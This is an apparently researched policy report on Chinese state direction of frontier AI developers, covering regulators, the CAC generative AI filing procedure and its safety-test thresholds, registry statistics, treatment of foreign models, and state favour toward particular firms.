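# Chinese State Direction of Frontier AI Development and National Champions

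## The question, the developers and the state bodies

The Chinese state directs the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, through published rules, permits, investment, control of scarce chips and private instructions to companies. But private firms train most of China's leading models. The best known of these firms, DeepSeek, showed with its R1 model in January 2025 that a Chinese developer could come close to the best American systems despite US restrictions on advanced chip sales.

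*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control over these firms when they believe the country is behind in technology and tighten it when they feel strong. After the national AI plan of 2017, ministries and cities invested heavily in the field and regulated it very little. Between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, regulators cracked down on the big technology companies and fined Alibaba alone $2.8 billion. Chinese leaders lost that confidence when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The internet regulator's draft rules for generative AI, published the following April, still required a standard of truth and accuracy that no developer could have met. Chinese scholars objected in print, Baidu and other companies lobbied in private, and the version released in July was much less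 strict. DeepSeek's success has since restored leaders' confidence, but the economy has stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan think this combination, new since 2017, makes the next policy shift harder to predict.

The question is whether Beijing is moving toward one or a few state-backed lines of frontier models or tolerates many. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, considers the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show" a fair summary. The state supplies electricity, computing sites, chips and trained people, and firms compete using these resources. Yu calls this arrangement managed pluralism. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a survey of regulation up to May of that year, likewise describes a central government that coordinates a more distributed industry than the American one.

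In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe a different impression from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Graylin writes that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, and that the company's valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it. The previous year's exhibition featured more than 100 models, and that number has since fallen dramatically. Yet three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry have started to build language models from scratch, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. Neither trend alone is much evidence about policy, since weak firms leave markets and new ones enter without government help.

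### Companies, products and lineages

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, uses a stricter definition that covers only the most capable models. This report includes models near the highest capability because the top American models have stayed a step ahead, as Luong also finds, and the stricter definition might exclude every Chinese model. As the highest available capability rises, a model that qualifies in January can stop qualifying by December if its developer does not improve it.

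A lineage is a series of models that one organisation trains from scratch and improves with its own team, data and methods. "From scratch" means without starting from somebody else's finished parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

Alibaba, for example, is one company with one lineage of models, Qwen. Many Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and by March 2026 Luong had counted more than 100,000 derivatives of them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If a bank adapts one of these into a customer-service chatbot, it has made a new product within the same lineage, so a count of products would be far higher than a count of lineages. Counting companies can mislead too. If Alibaba bought Moonshot, the startup behind the Kimi models, China would have one fewer company, but the number of lineages would fall only if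 one of the two teams stopped training.

DeepSeek used distillation to make a set of small models, training finished Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of R1. (Llama is the open-weight family of the American company Meta.) The small models carry DeepSeek's name but descend from Qwen's and Llama's parameters. Luong gives Qwen and Llama as the base of R1 itself, which is right only for these small versions; the full R1 was built on DeepSeek's own V3. Two Chinese startups, Baichuan and 01.AI, used Llama's published architecture, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the German research institute MERICS. A firm that borrows an architecture but trains its own parameters from scratch has a separate lineage, although its model may inherit weaknesses in the design.

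A national champion is a firm the state favours with money, access or protection because it expects the firm to serve national aims. A subsidy open to every startup does not make its recipients champions, and a government can have several champions in one industry. Huawei is the clearest case, though only in chips. MERICS describes it as heading the country's semiconductor "national team" in all but name, and puts its share of the production capacity at SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, at as much as 70 percent. Huawei's position in chips does not show that the state has also chosen its language models over those of other firms.

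Having more lineages can reduce some AI risks and increase others. With few lineages, regulators have few laboratories to inspect, and developers have less reason to skimp on testing to beat a rival to release. But a flaw in one model then reaches a large part of the country at once, through every product built on it. With many lineages, each flaw does less damage, but developers race harder and there are more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each lineage has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. With two lineages, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent; with ten it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If harm is proportional to a model's share of users, and the lineages split users evenly, the expected harm is the same in both cases, but failures are rarer and larger with two lineages. If one failure can be catastrophic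 whatever the model's market share, for instance because the model gives real help with a biological weapon, ten lineages are much worse than two. The failures may also not be independent, because developers who share designs and data can share flaws.

### The developers

The table lists the twelve developers that matter most for the question. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that their origins are more varied than those of American developers. One began as a side project at a hedge fund, and another belongs to a food-delivery company.

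| Developer | Parent or origin | Model family |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek V and R series |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group | Qwen |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok and Douyin | Doubao (Seed) |
| Moonshot AI | Startup, Beijing | Kimi |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Spin-off from Tsinghua University | GLM |
| MiniMax | Startup, Shanghai | MiniMax M series |
| Tencent | Owner of WeChat; games | Hunyuan |
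| StepFun | Startup, Shanghai | Step |
| Baidu | Search engine | Ernie |
| Huawei | Telecom equipment and chips | Pangu |
| Xiaomi | Phones and consumer electronics | MiMo |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat |

Gul refers to dozens of companies with competitive models and also names iFlytek, SenseTime and Baichuan. This count covers firms that maintain a model family, so it gives little indication of how many are at the frontier with a model lineage of their own. Gul still sees the number of firms as a strength, because China would remain competitive if one or two of them faltered.

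Five of the twelve (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) do little besides AI. The other seven can fund models with revenue from shopping, advertising, phones or meal deliveries. The state probably has different kinds of leverage over the two groups. A startup can fail without chips or capital, so an official who controls either has considerable power over it. Tencent and Alibaba can survive without subsidies, but regulators could make trouble for their many other businesses.

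The state also trains models itself through the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the InternLM family and runs OpenCompass, a large system for testing models. In the WAIC report, Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to private developers' models, so it is better described as another developer with unusual testing skills than as a regulator.

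### The state bodies and their powers

No single ministry runs AI policy, and outsiders cannot see clearly how agencies compete for control of it. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is the most useful guide to the bodies involved, though Sheehan warns that parts of it are informed speculation. The ministries and agencies described below issue almost all AI regulation, but the Communist Party bodies above and inside them hold the real political power.

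The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and public AI services. It wrote most of the country's binding AI rules and set up compulsory testing and registration of models before release, so it can delay a launch. It also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. For most of the past five years, the CAC focused mainly on political content. More recently, its subordinate bodies have also addressed cyberattacks, AI agents and the loss of human control.

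The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning body, has great influence over funding, plays a central part in building the national computing network and leads the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. It can also block deals. On 27 April 2026 it prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, in a one-line statement (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). *The Manus Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign-investment security review to undo a cross-border AI deal. Sheehan adds that after ChatGPT's release the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across all ministries. No public document establishes that role, and Sheehan could not confirm how it works.

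The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls, including a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, in Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). From that day, companies had to register before exporting anything on the draft list.

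The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led AI policy in 2017, but the CAC and then the NDRC have since taken over that role. MOST still funds major national projects. Since March 2023 it has also served as the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), and so advises the leadership on where the technology is going. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's rules, and its institutes write standards and test and certify products. Both ministries can help or hinder a developer, but neither has an obvious veto over a new model.

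The state-asset regulator, SASAC, exercises the state's ownership rights over the large central enterprises, including the three national telecom operators. None of the twelve developers belongs to SASAC. It influences them indirectly, through what state enterprises buy, which clouds they operate and where they invest.

Provincial and city governments don't decide who may build a frontier model, but they provide much of the practical help. MERICS found that local vouchers typically covered 20 to 50 percent of a startup's computing costs, and that Shenzhen, the most generous city, set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for them. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, Luong reports. Cities also offer offices and introductions to their leaders, and companies often value the introductions most, according to Graylin. Local officials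 are assessed by their superiors on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so every city has a reason to keep its own AI company in business, whatever the central government may think about the total number. Many cities also ask for shares in the startups, but firms with plans abroad often resist because a state shareholder can be a liability there.

### Four questions about each instrument

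How each of these powers affects the number of lineages depends on whether it blocks entry, favours particular firms, forces mergers, or binds all firms alike.

A barrier to entry lets existing lineages continue but keeps new ones out. State favour works more slowly. The favoured firm gets chips, money or customers that its rivals lack, and the rivals, though not shut down, may fall behind the frontier a generation or two later. A forced merger can remove a lineage at once, but only if the merged company stops one of its training programmes. A rule that binds everyone alike should leave the number of lineages unchanged, though it can still reduce the number of smaller firms, because a startup spends a larger part of its budget on compliance than Alibaba does.

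State measures often fit more than one description. A city's computing vouchers favour startups over giants and local firms over outsiders, yet they pick no champion and probably raise the number of lineages. The Manus decision looks like heavy state control, but it blocked a foreign buyer. It did not shut any Chinese developer out of the field or push two of them to combine. Any assessment must also consider what would have happened without state action. Training costs alone could drive half the developers out of business, and if the state merely declined to rescue them, the result would look from outside much like planned consolidation.

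### How far to trust the evidence

A published rule, such as Announcement No. 48, is the best evidence of what companies must do, but weaker evidence of what happens in practice. Singer and Sheehan note that many provisions of the CAC's earlier rules were too vague to enforce, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

Company filings are a strong source on state funding. A developer that sells shares to the public, as MiniMax has done in Hong Kong, must disclose its main shareholders and its accounts, and its directors are legally liable for false statements. Filings are much less likely to record advice that an official gives by phone.

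Statements by named officials and on-the-record spokespeople commit their ministry, though the ministry can change its position more easily than it can change a rule. In MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), which gives answers to the press on the export catalogue, the spokesperson explained that installing a restricted model abroad would count as a technology export, while letting foreigners use it over the internet would not. Announcement No. 48 does not make this distinction as clearly, and companies will rely on the explanation until the ministry says otherwise.

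Anonymous reports are the weakest kind of evidence and, on this subject, the most common, but they can still be right. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that MOFCOM was consulting companies about export controls on advanced models and chip technology. In Shanghai that same month, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' parameters. Graylin suggested three possible explanations: the laboratories did not know yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than a general move to closed models. The October announcement favours the third. MOFCOM did announce controls on AI technology, but it exempted whatever was already public through open-source release and promised near-automatic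 permission for new open-source releases.

Accounts by analysts who cite unnamed contacts, as Graylin and Sheehan both do, deserve about the same trust as press reports with anonymous sources, with some credit for the analyst's experience. The export story was also easy to check, because a planned rule eventually appears in print. A private instruction to one company may never appear, so the best available check is whether several outlets with separate sources report it and whether the company then behaves as if it were true.

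## How generative AI services are filed with the Cyberspace Administration

A company that wants to offer a chatbot, an image generator or another generative AI service to the Chinese public usually has to file it with the CAC first. The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC issued in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the NDRC, MOST and MIIT. The first draft required output to be accurate, but the final Measures only require providers to take "effective measures" to make it more accurate.

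### Which services the rules cover

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that only sells access through an API, which lets other software call the model, also counts as a provider. Companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. So without filing, a bank can run a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train a frontier model and write papers about it. The Measures do not mention publishing a model's parameters.

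This exemption limits the CAC's influence over the number of lineages. By withholding a filing, the CAC can cut a developer off from Chinese users and their revenue. Under the Measures, the developer may still train models and sell to customers abroad. A startup that depends on domestic subscriptions would still be in serious trouble, while DeepSeek, which is backed by a hedge fund, could probably last much longer.

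Article 17 requires providers of services offered to the public that have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The phrase roughly covers services that could spread opinions or help people organise, but the Interim Measures do not define it, and practitioners read it broadly. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for the consultancy AppInChina, lists coding assistants, translation tools and customer-support functions among the products that may need a filing. AppInChina sells help with filings, so it has a reason to read the rule broadly, but *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of the registry for the newsletter ChinaTalk, also says that every public-facing model must go through the procedure before launch.

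Article 17 refers only to a security assessment and the older algorithm filing. The CAC has chosen to apply that article through a separate filing for generative AI services, with its own lists and numbers. The Measures therefore set no deadline for a decision, list no grounds for refusal and provide no appeal.

### Filing, registration and algorithm filing

A provider must make a full filing if it trained the model itself, changed the model's parameters, or runs a copy of an open-weight model on its own servers. A product that directly calls a model someone else has already filed needs only registration with the local cyberspace office. Sabio describes registration as lighter than filing but not automatic, since the operator is still responsible for content controls, privacy, complaints and labelling AI output.

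An app built on a filed model can need its own procedure, though many companies assume that the model's filing covers it. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), an article by two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, describes a company that connected its app to a filed model and launched it without completing any procedure of its own. During an inspection, the local office decided that the app was itself a public service and ordered the company to correct the problem.

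The line between filing and registration is unclear for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a company's own data. A product that only adds prompts to a filed model, or connects it to a library of company documents, normally needs registration rather than filing. According to 朱 and 吕, no published rule specifies how much fine-tuning makes filing necessary. They would consider whether the model's parameters changed, whether its abilities changed materially, and whether the company now controls it independently. A firm that fine-tunes Qwen to mark homework can therefore appear on the same list as Alibaba, which is one reason the number of filings does not equal the number of model lineages.

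Algorithm filing is an older procedure that also covers systems that rank or recommend content without generating any. Law firms and consultants call the combination of algorithm filing and generative AI filing "dual filing", but describe it differently. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Fangda Partners, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a product with a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. They write that the company makes a generative AI filing for the model and algorithm filings for the two algorithms. Sabio writes that the generative part may need both types of filing, and the wording of Article 17 supports this.

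### From self-assessment to filing number

A developer first tests its own model and writes up the results. Sabio's list of the written material also includes the model's architecture and version, any foundation model it is built on, the training methods, the computing resources, and the origin and scale of the training data, along with licences and purchase contracts. For a frontier developer, these are some of its most valuable secrets. The Measures require officials to keep them confidential, but the CAC still learns more about how each company builds its models than any competitor does.

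The company submits all this to the cyberspace office of the province where it is registered. Requirements vary by province, and no single public checklist covers the whole country, so Sabio advises companies to consult the office before preparing their documents. Officials may then test the product themselves through accounts that the company provides. A common cause of delay is a product that does not match its paperwork, such as when the safety assessment describes a filter that does not work in the test version. The company has to fix such problems and answer further questions, sometimes over several rounds.

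The filing ends at the national level. In its two-monthly notices, the CAC counts services that have completed filing with the national office and leaves registrations to the local offices. The Measures do not describe what the national office checks or whether it can reject a filing that satisfied the province. Once a service completes filing, the CAC adds it to a public list and the provider receives a number. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), repeats the requirement that providers show the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

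Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a product that deploys an existing one. At a press conference in February 2026, officials in Beijing said the average had fallen to two months. They credited one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That average may leave out the time a company spends on preparation, and Sabio warns that no processing time is guaranteed.

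### The numerical tests

Developers test against a national standard, the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It took effect that November. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading obscenity or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

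| What the developer tests | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords, with 200 for each "core values" risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination; weekly updates |
| Questions for testing generated content | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks; monthly updates |
| Generated content | At least 90 percent free of the listed risks, in a manual sample of 1,000 questions and again in an automated sample of 1,000 |
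| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of at least 500; the model refuses at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model must answer | Bank of at least 500; the model refuses at most 5 percent of a sample of 300 |
| Sources of training data | No use of a source with more than 5 percent illegal or harmful content |
| Filtered training data | At least 96 percent clean in a manual sample of 4,000 items, and 98 percent in an automated check of a tenth of the data |

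The 90 percent threshold applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it, so a developer cannot reach it by adding a keyword filter. The developer also cannot train the model to decline everything political, because the questions it must answer cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroes.

Suppose a startup tests a new model on the smallest permitted samples. Human reviewers find 62 bad answers in 1,000, a pass rate of 93.8 percent, and the automated check flags 88 in another 1,000, a pass rate of 91.2 percent. Both rates are above the required 90 percent. The model also passes the test of questions it should refuse, refusing 288 of 300, or 96 percent. But it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7 percent, and the limit is 5 percent. Because a model must meet every threshold, it fails the assessment of its output.

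The startup can make the model only slightly less cautious. If a retrained version refuses 12 of the ordinary questions (4 percent) but answers 18 of the forbidden ones, its refusal rate on those falls to 94 percent and it fails again. Because the samples are small, a model that refuses 4 percent of ordinary questions in the long run would still exceed the limit of 15 refusals by chance in about one test out of seven.

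The "GB/T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. Most of its thresholds are in an appendix "for reference", and only the 90 percent pass rate and the 5 percent limit on data sources are in the main text. The standard's recommended status and the placement of its thresholds matter less than they seem to, because its introduction lists filing and registration among its intended uses. China Briefing, a publication of the advisory firm Dezan Shira, also notes that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has obeyed binding law.

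A greater weakness is that developers build their own question banks, so they can make the test easy. Live testing by officials provides a check, though the CAC does not publish the results. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts how closely companies will follow the standards in their rush to release models.

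Five of the twelve main developers helped draft the *Basic Safety Requirements*: DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and, through their cloud companies, Alibaba and Huawei. The thresholds do not seem written to be hard for newcomers to meet, though established firms can use a drafting role that way. They are the same for every provider, and a well-organised startup could assemble the required 10,000 keywords and 3,000 test questions.

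### The number of filings

The CAC announces new filings every two months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the first additions of 2026. In the business newspaper Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports a total of 988 filed services as of June 30, and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports another 124 in July and August.

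| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 | MLex |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 | Digital Policy Alert; totals from 朱 and 吕 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 | Yicai |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 | Yicai |
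| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 | CAC |

The series adds up exactly at every step, so the CAC does not appear to subtract services that have closed. The total therefore counts every filing ever completed and is a poor measure of how many services are still running.

The CAC completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, from 49 in March and April to 224 in September and October. Part of the increase is probably due to a national campaign against irregular AI applications, which began in April 2026 and made missing filings and registrations one of its first targets.

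Local governments have their own reasons to want more filings. Qian found that many of them cite the number of locally filed models as a measure of innovation, and that dozens of cities pay a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80 percent of the filed models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the city's share at 30 percent, although the 216 models its officials reported in February were closer to 27 percent of the national total.

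So the provincial offices that receive the applications belong to provinces that compete to have more of them. This makes it harder to use the procedure to reduce the number of developers, at least until an application reaches the national office. It also makes the number of filed models a poor measure of progress, since some may exist mainly because a city paid for them.

### Cost and delay for new developers

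Agents charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a generative AI filing, China Briefing reports. The smallest of the usual city rewards is six times the highest fee. The main expense is staff time for tests, data records, content monitoring and corrections, which burdens small teams most. This expense is still small for a company that trains frontier models. Qian reports that MiniMax spent about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, almost fifty times the highest agent fee. That sum excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

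Delay could hurt developers more than the cost of filing, because a model can lose its place near the frontier within months. But developers mostly wait only once, because the registry lists model families. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share the entry "DeepSeek", and Qian describes version updates as generally invisible. The standard requires developers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and Sabio says they must also report changes to the information they filed. Few seem to report changes, as the CAC notice for September and October lists 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing.

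The filing system gives established developers an advantage. DeepSeek can release a new version under its existing entry, while a newcomer with an equally good model waits two to five months before it can serve the Chinese public. In the meantime, the newcomer can sell abroad or publish its research. The delay might deprive a startup of good publicity for one funding round, but it is unlikely to determine whether the startup builds a frontier model at all.

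The pattern of entry is consistent with this. Qian found a surge of newly developed models in the registry about six months after the release of R1, and attributes it partly to developers hurrying to compete with DeepSeek. The CAC could have slowed approvals then to protect DeepSeek's position or hold the number of developers steady, but the filings went through at about the usual speed. The surge is weaker evidence about the frontier, where filings by leading developers slowed in 2025. Qian thinks this is because most of them already had a flagship model on the list and were improving it in ways the registry doesn't record.

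### Foreign models

Filing is much harder for services that use foreign models. Neither the Interim Measures nor the current standard explicitly requires a service to use a model already filed in China. The Measures require foundation models to have "lawful sources", and the standard recommends that providers disclose which model they use. But an app that calls an unfiled foreign model normally cannot take the registration route. It needs a full filing, for which the foreign developer would have to document its training data and help with the safety tests. Sabio advises most foreign companies to work through a Chinese entity and use a model already on the list.

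Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies use technical means to block services supplied directly from abroad if they break the rules. Yin and colleagues add that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously when they depend on foreign services or infrastructure, because these are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the required content controls.

Most Chinese app makers will choose a filed domestic model, because it requires only a short local procedure, while a foreign model requires a long national one with an uncertain outcome. This shelters Chinese lineages from foreign competition at home, though they still compete with one another. It probably allows China to support more lineages, since revenue that might have gone to American developers stays in the domestic market. Foreign ownership alone does not exclude a company from the registry, where Qian found a few foreign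 firms, including Tesla.

Apple's experience is the best-documented case of a long delay. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024) reports that a senior CAC official told the Financial Times in November 2024 that foreign device makers would face a "difficult and long process" if they used their own models and a "simple and straightforward" one if they used approved Chinese models. Apple chose the second route and announced a partnership with Alibaba in February 2025. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that the applications had stalled at the CAC because of tension between China and the United States. The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war* attributes the report to two people familiar with the matter.

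The CAC cleared Apple Intelligence, with technology from Alibaba and Baidu, for iPhones in July 2026, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*. That was 17 months after the partnership became public. A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) shows that by 9 November the filing also covered Apple's tablets and laptops.

The length of the wait is well established, but the political explanation rests on two unnamed people. Another possible explanation is that officials were waiting for rules that fitted the product. Apple's service runs on the phone itself, and the standard's requirements for on-device models took effect only in November 2025. The CAC then cleared seven on-device phone services, including Apple's, that same month. Still, a typical filing takes two to five months, and the CAC could have delayed this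 one for political reasons under the Measures.

### Refusals and enforcement

The two-monthly notices report completed filings but not the number of refused, withdrawn or pending applications, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. Neither Qian nor the lawyers name a leading Chinese developer that the CAC turned down. This is only weak evidence that it turned none down, because a company whose filing is in trouble would rather fix the problem quietly than discuss it. Sabio's partial list of filed models includes nine of the twelve main developers, and the other three, StepFun, Xiaomi and Meituan, may also have completed filings.

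Enforcement against smaller services is easier to see. According to 朱 and 吕, officials in the first stage of the 2026 campaign acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, removed more than six million pieces of illegal content and penalised some 26,000 accounts. The campaign covered missing filings as well as unsafe training data, weak content filters and misuse of AI-generated material, and the published product total does not separate them. That total is about six times the number of all filings and registrations combined, which suggests that many AI products had been operating without either.

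Under the Interim Measures, officials normally begin with a warning or an order to correct the problem, and can suspend a service if the operator refuses or the case is serious. Yin and colleagues write that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content. They also mention that prosecutors have charged the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic material the AI generated. None of the known enforcement cases involves a frontier developer. A company that spends hundreds of millions of yuan on a model has little reason to risk that investment by operating without a filing number.

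### A content gate or a licence

The filing system may exist to keep forbidden content from the public, in which case any provider with adequate controls can pass. Or it may be a de facto licence, which the state can give to the developers it prefers and withhold from the rest.

The rules themselves fit the first reading better. Twenty-nine of the 31 risks concern illegal, discriminatory, commercially improper or otherwise harmful content, and CSET reads the standards as a response to the leadership's worry about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. The standard has no test for whether a model helps with weapons or escapes human control, although the item on endangering national security could be read to cover both. It has no criteria for a developer's strategic value, ownership or technical ability. The Measures also use different terms for filing and licensing. Article 17 refers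 to filing, while Article 23 separately covers cases where other laws require an administrative permit.

The regulator has completed filings at a rising rate, so it is unlikely to be trying to concentrate the industry. It also does not favour state-owned companies in the registry. In Qian's data, which run to November 2025, private firms had led both the development and the deployment of models since 2023, while the state-owned China Mobile had filed three models and China Telecom five. Qian concludes that the ecosystem is less centralised and more commercial than talk of a national AI race implies.

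The 1,245 filings do not rule out strict selection at the frontier, because the CAC could approve a thousand homework tutors and medical assistants and still hold back a rival to DeepSeek. Officials could also have favoured some developers early on. Z.ai and MiniMax filed models almost a year before most other startups, which Qian attributes to their technical readiness and good understanding of the regulators. Qian also suspects that the state may have coordinated an influx of developers in mid-2023. If officials were picking winners, that did not stop DeepSeek from later becoming more famous than Z.ai and MiniMax.

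The case for the second reading rests mainly on what the CAC could do. It has no deadline for decisions, publishes no grounds for refusal and does not have to explain delays. A Chinese startup that depends on domestic users could run out of money in the 17 months that Apple waited. Another round of questions about the startup's training data would have the same effect as a refusal, and the delay would look like ordinary bureaucracy from outside. This possibility may already make developers more willing to follow informal guidance on other matters.

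On present evidence, the filing system screens content from Chinese developers and is a considerable barrier to foreign ones. It affects domestic firms about equally, slows newcomers by a few months and has probably not eliminated any line of frontier models. The CAC could use it as a licensing system without amending the Measures. The first sign of this would be a strong Chinese model that stays off the list for much longer than five months while its rivals' models are added.

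In July 2026, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published a draft that would sort AI applications into five levels of risk. According to China Briefing, these levels could become the basis for stricter filing or for real licensing of the riskiest applications. The draft grades applications rather than the companies that train models, and the committee is taking comments until September 2027, so it will not affect the number of developers soon.

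## How the state names favoured firms and instructs them

The filing system applies the same tests to every Chinese developer, but the state also singles out particular AI companies. It once did this through an official list and now relies mostly on invitations, praise and private requests.

### The national team of 2017

In November 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) chose four companies to build "open innovation platforms" for AI: Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice recognition. MOST announced the choices at the launch of a major national AI project, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. The press called the four companies the "national team". SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and in August 2019 the ministry expanded the programme to 15 platforms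 and left it open to further applicants.

DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) gives the best account of what the national team title brought companies. The main benefit was access that only the state could grant. Baidu got space to test self-driving cars, Tencent got public medical data, and SenseTime got access to surveillance systems. iFlytek worked with the Shanghai courts on software for handling cases. In return, the companies had to share data and open-source software, support smaller firms and submit annual progress reports.

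The industry ministry, MIIT, ran its own selection. It planned to choose no more than three companies in each of 17 priority areas and promised them "great support and promotion", according to South China Morning Post's *China to boost its 'national team'*. Even when Beijing picked companies openly, it wanted a few in each field. DigiChina also found many team members competing in one another's designated fields, and suggested that the programme's open standards could help prevent any one company from dominating.

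Of the first five members, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent are among today's twelve main developers. iFlytek and SenseTime still maintain model families but are less prominent. DeepSeek and Moonshot got close to the frontier without ever being on the list. Both were founded in 2023, so the ministry did not overlook them.

The ministry organised the list by application, and the first five fields did not include general-purpose language models. Hospital scans and traffic data are of little use for training a chatbot, so the companies' privileges did not carry over to language models. The privileges may not have mattered much even in the original fields, since DigiChina thought the companies would probably have built similar platforms without central planning. Alibaba's success with Qwen is therefore poor evidence that the national champion title turns companies into frontier developers.

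### Who meets Xi Jinping and the premier

On 17 February 2025, Xi met dozens of private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, describes how Chinese commentators studied the footage and drew seating charts to work out which companies were most favoured. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sat in the front row with the founders of Alibaba and Tencent, though the chairman of a dairy company also sat there, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*.

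Premier Li Qiang holds smaller meetings where business leaders and experts comment on the economy and on draft policies. The table shows which of the twelve developers attended these events.

| Date | Host | Developers present | Some of the other guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2025 | Xi Jinping | Huawei and Xiaomi (both spoke), Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, DeepSeek | Carmaker BYD, robot maker Unitree, farming group New Hope |
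| 2025 | Li Qiang | DeepSeek | |
| 19 January 2026 | Li Qiang | MiniMax | State Grid, Peking University, a badminton player |
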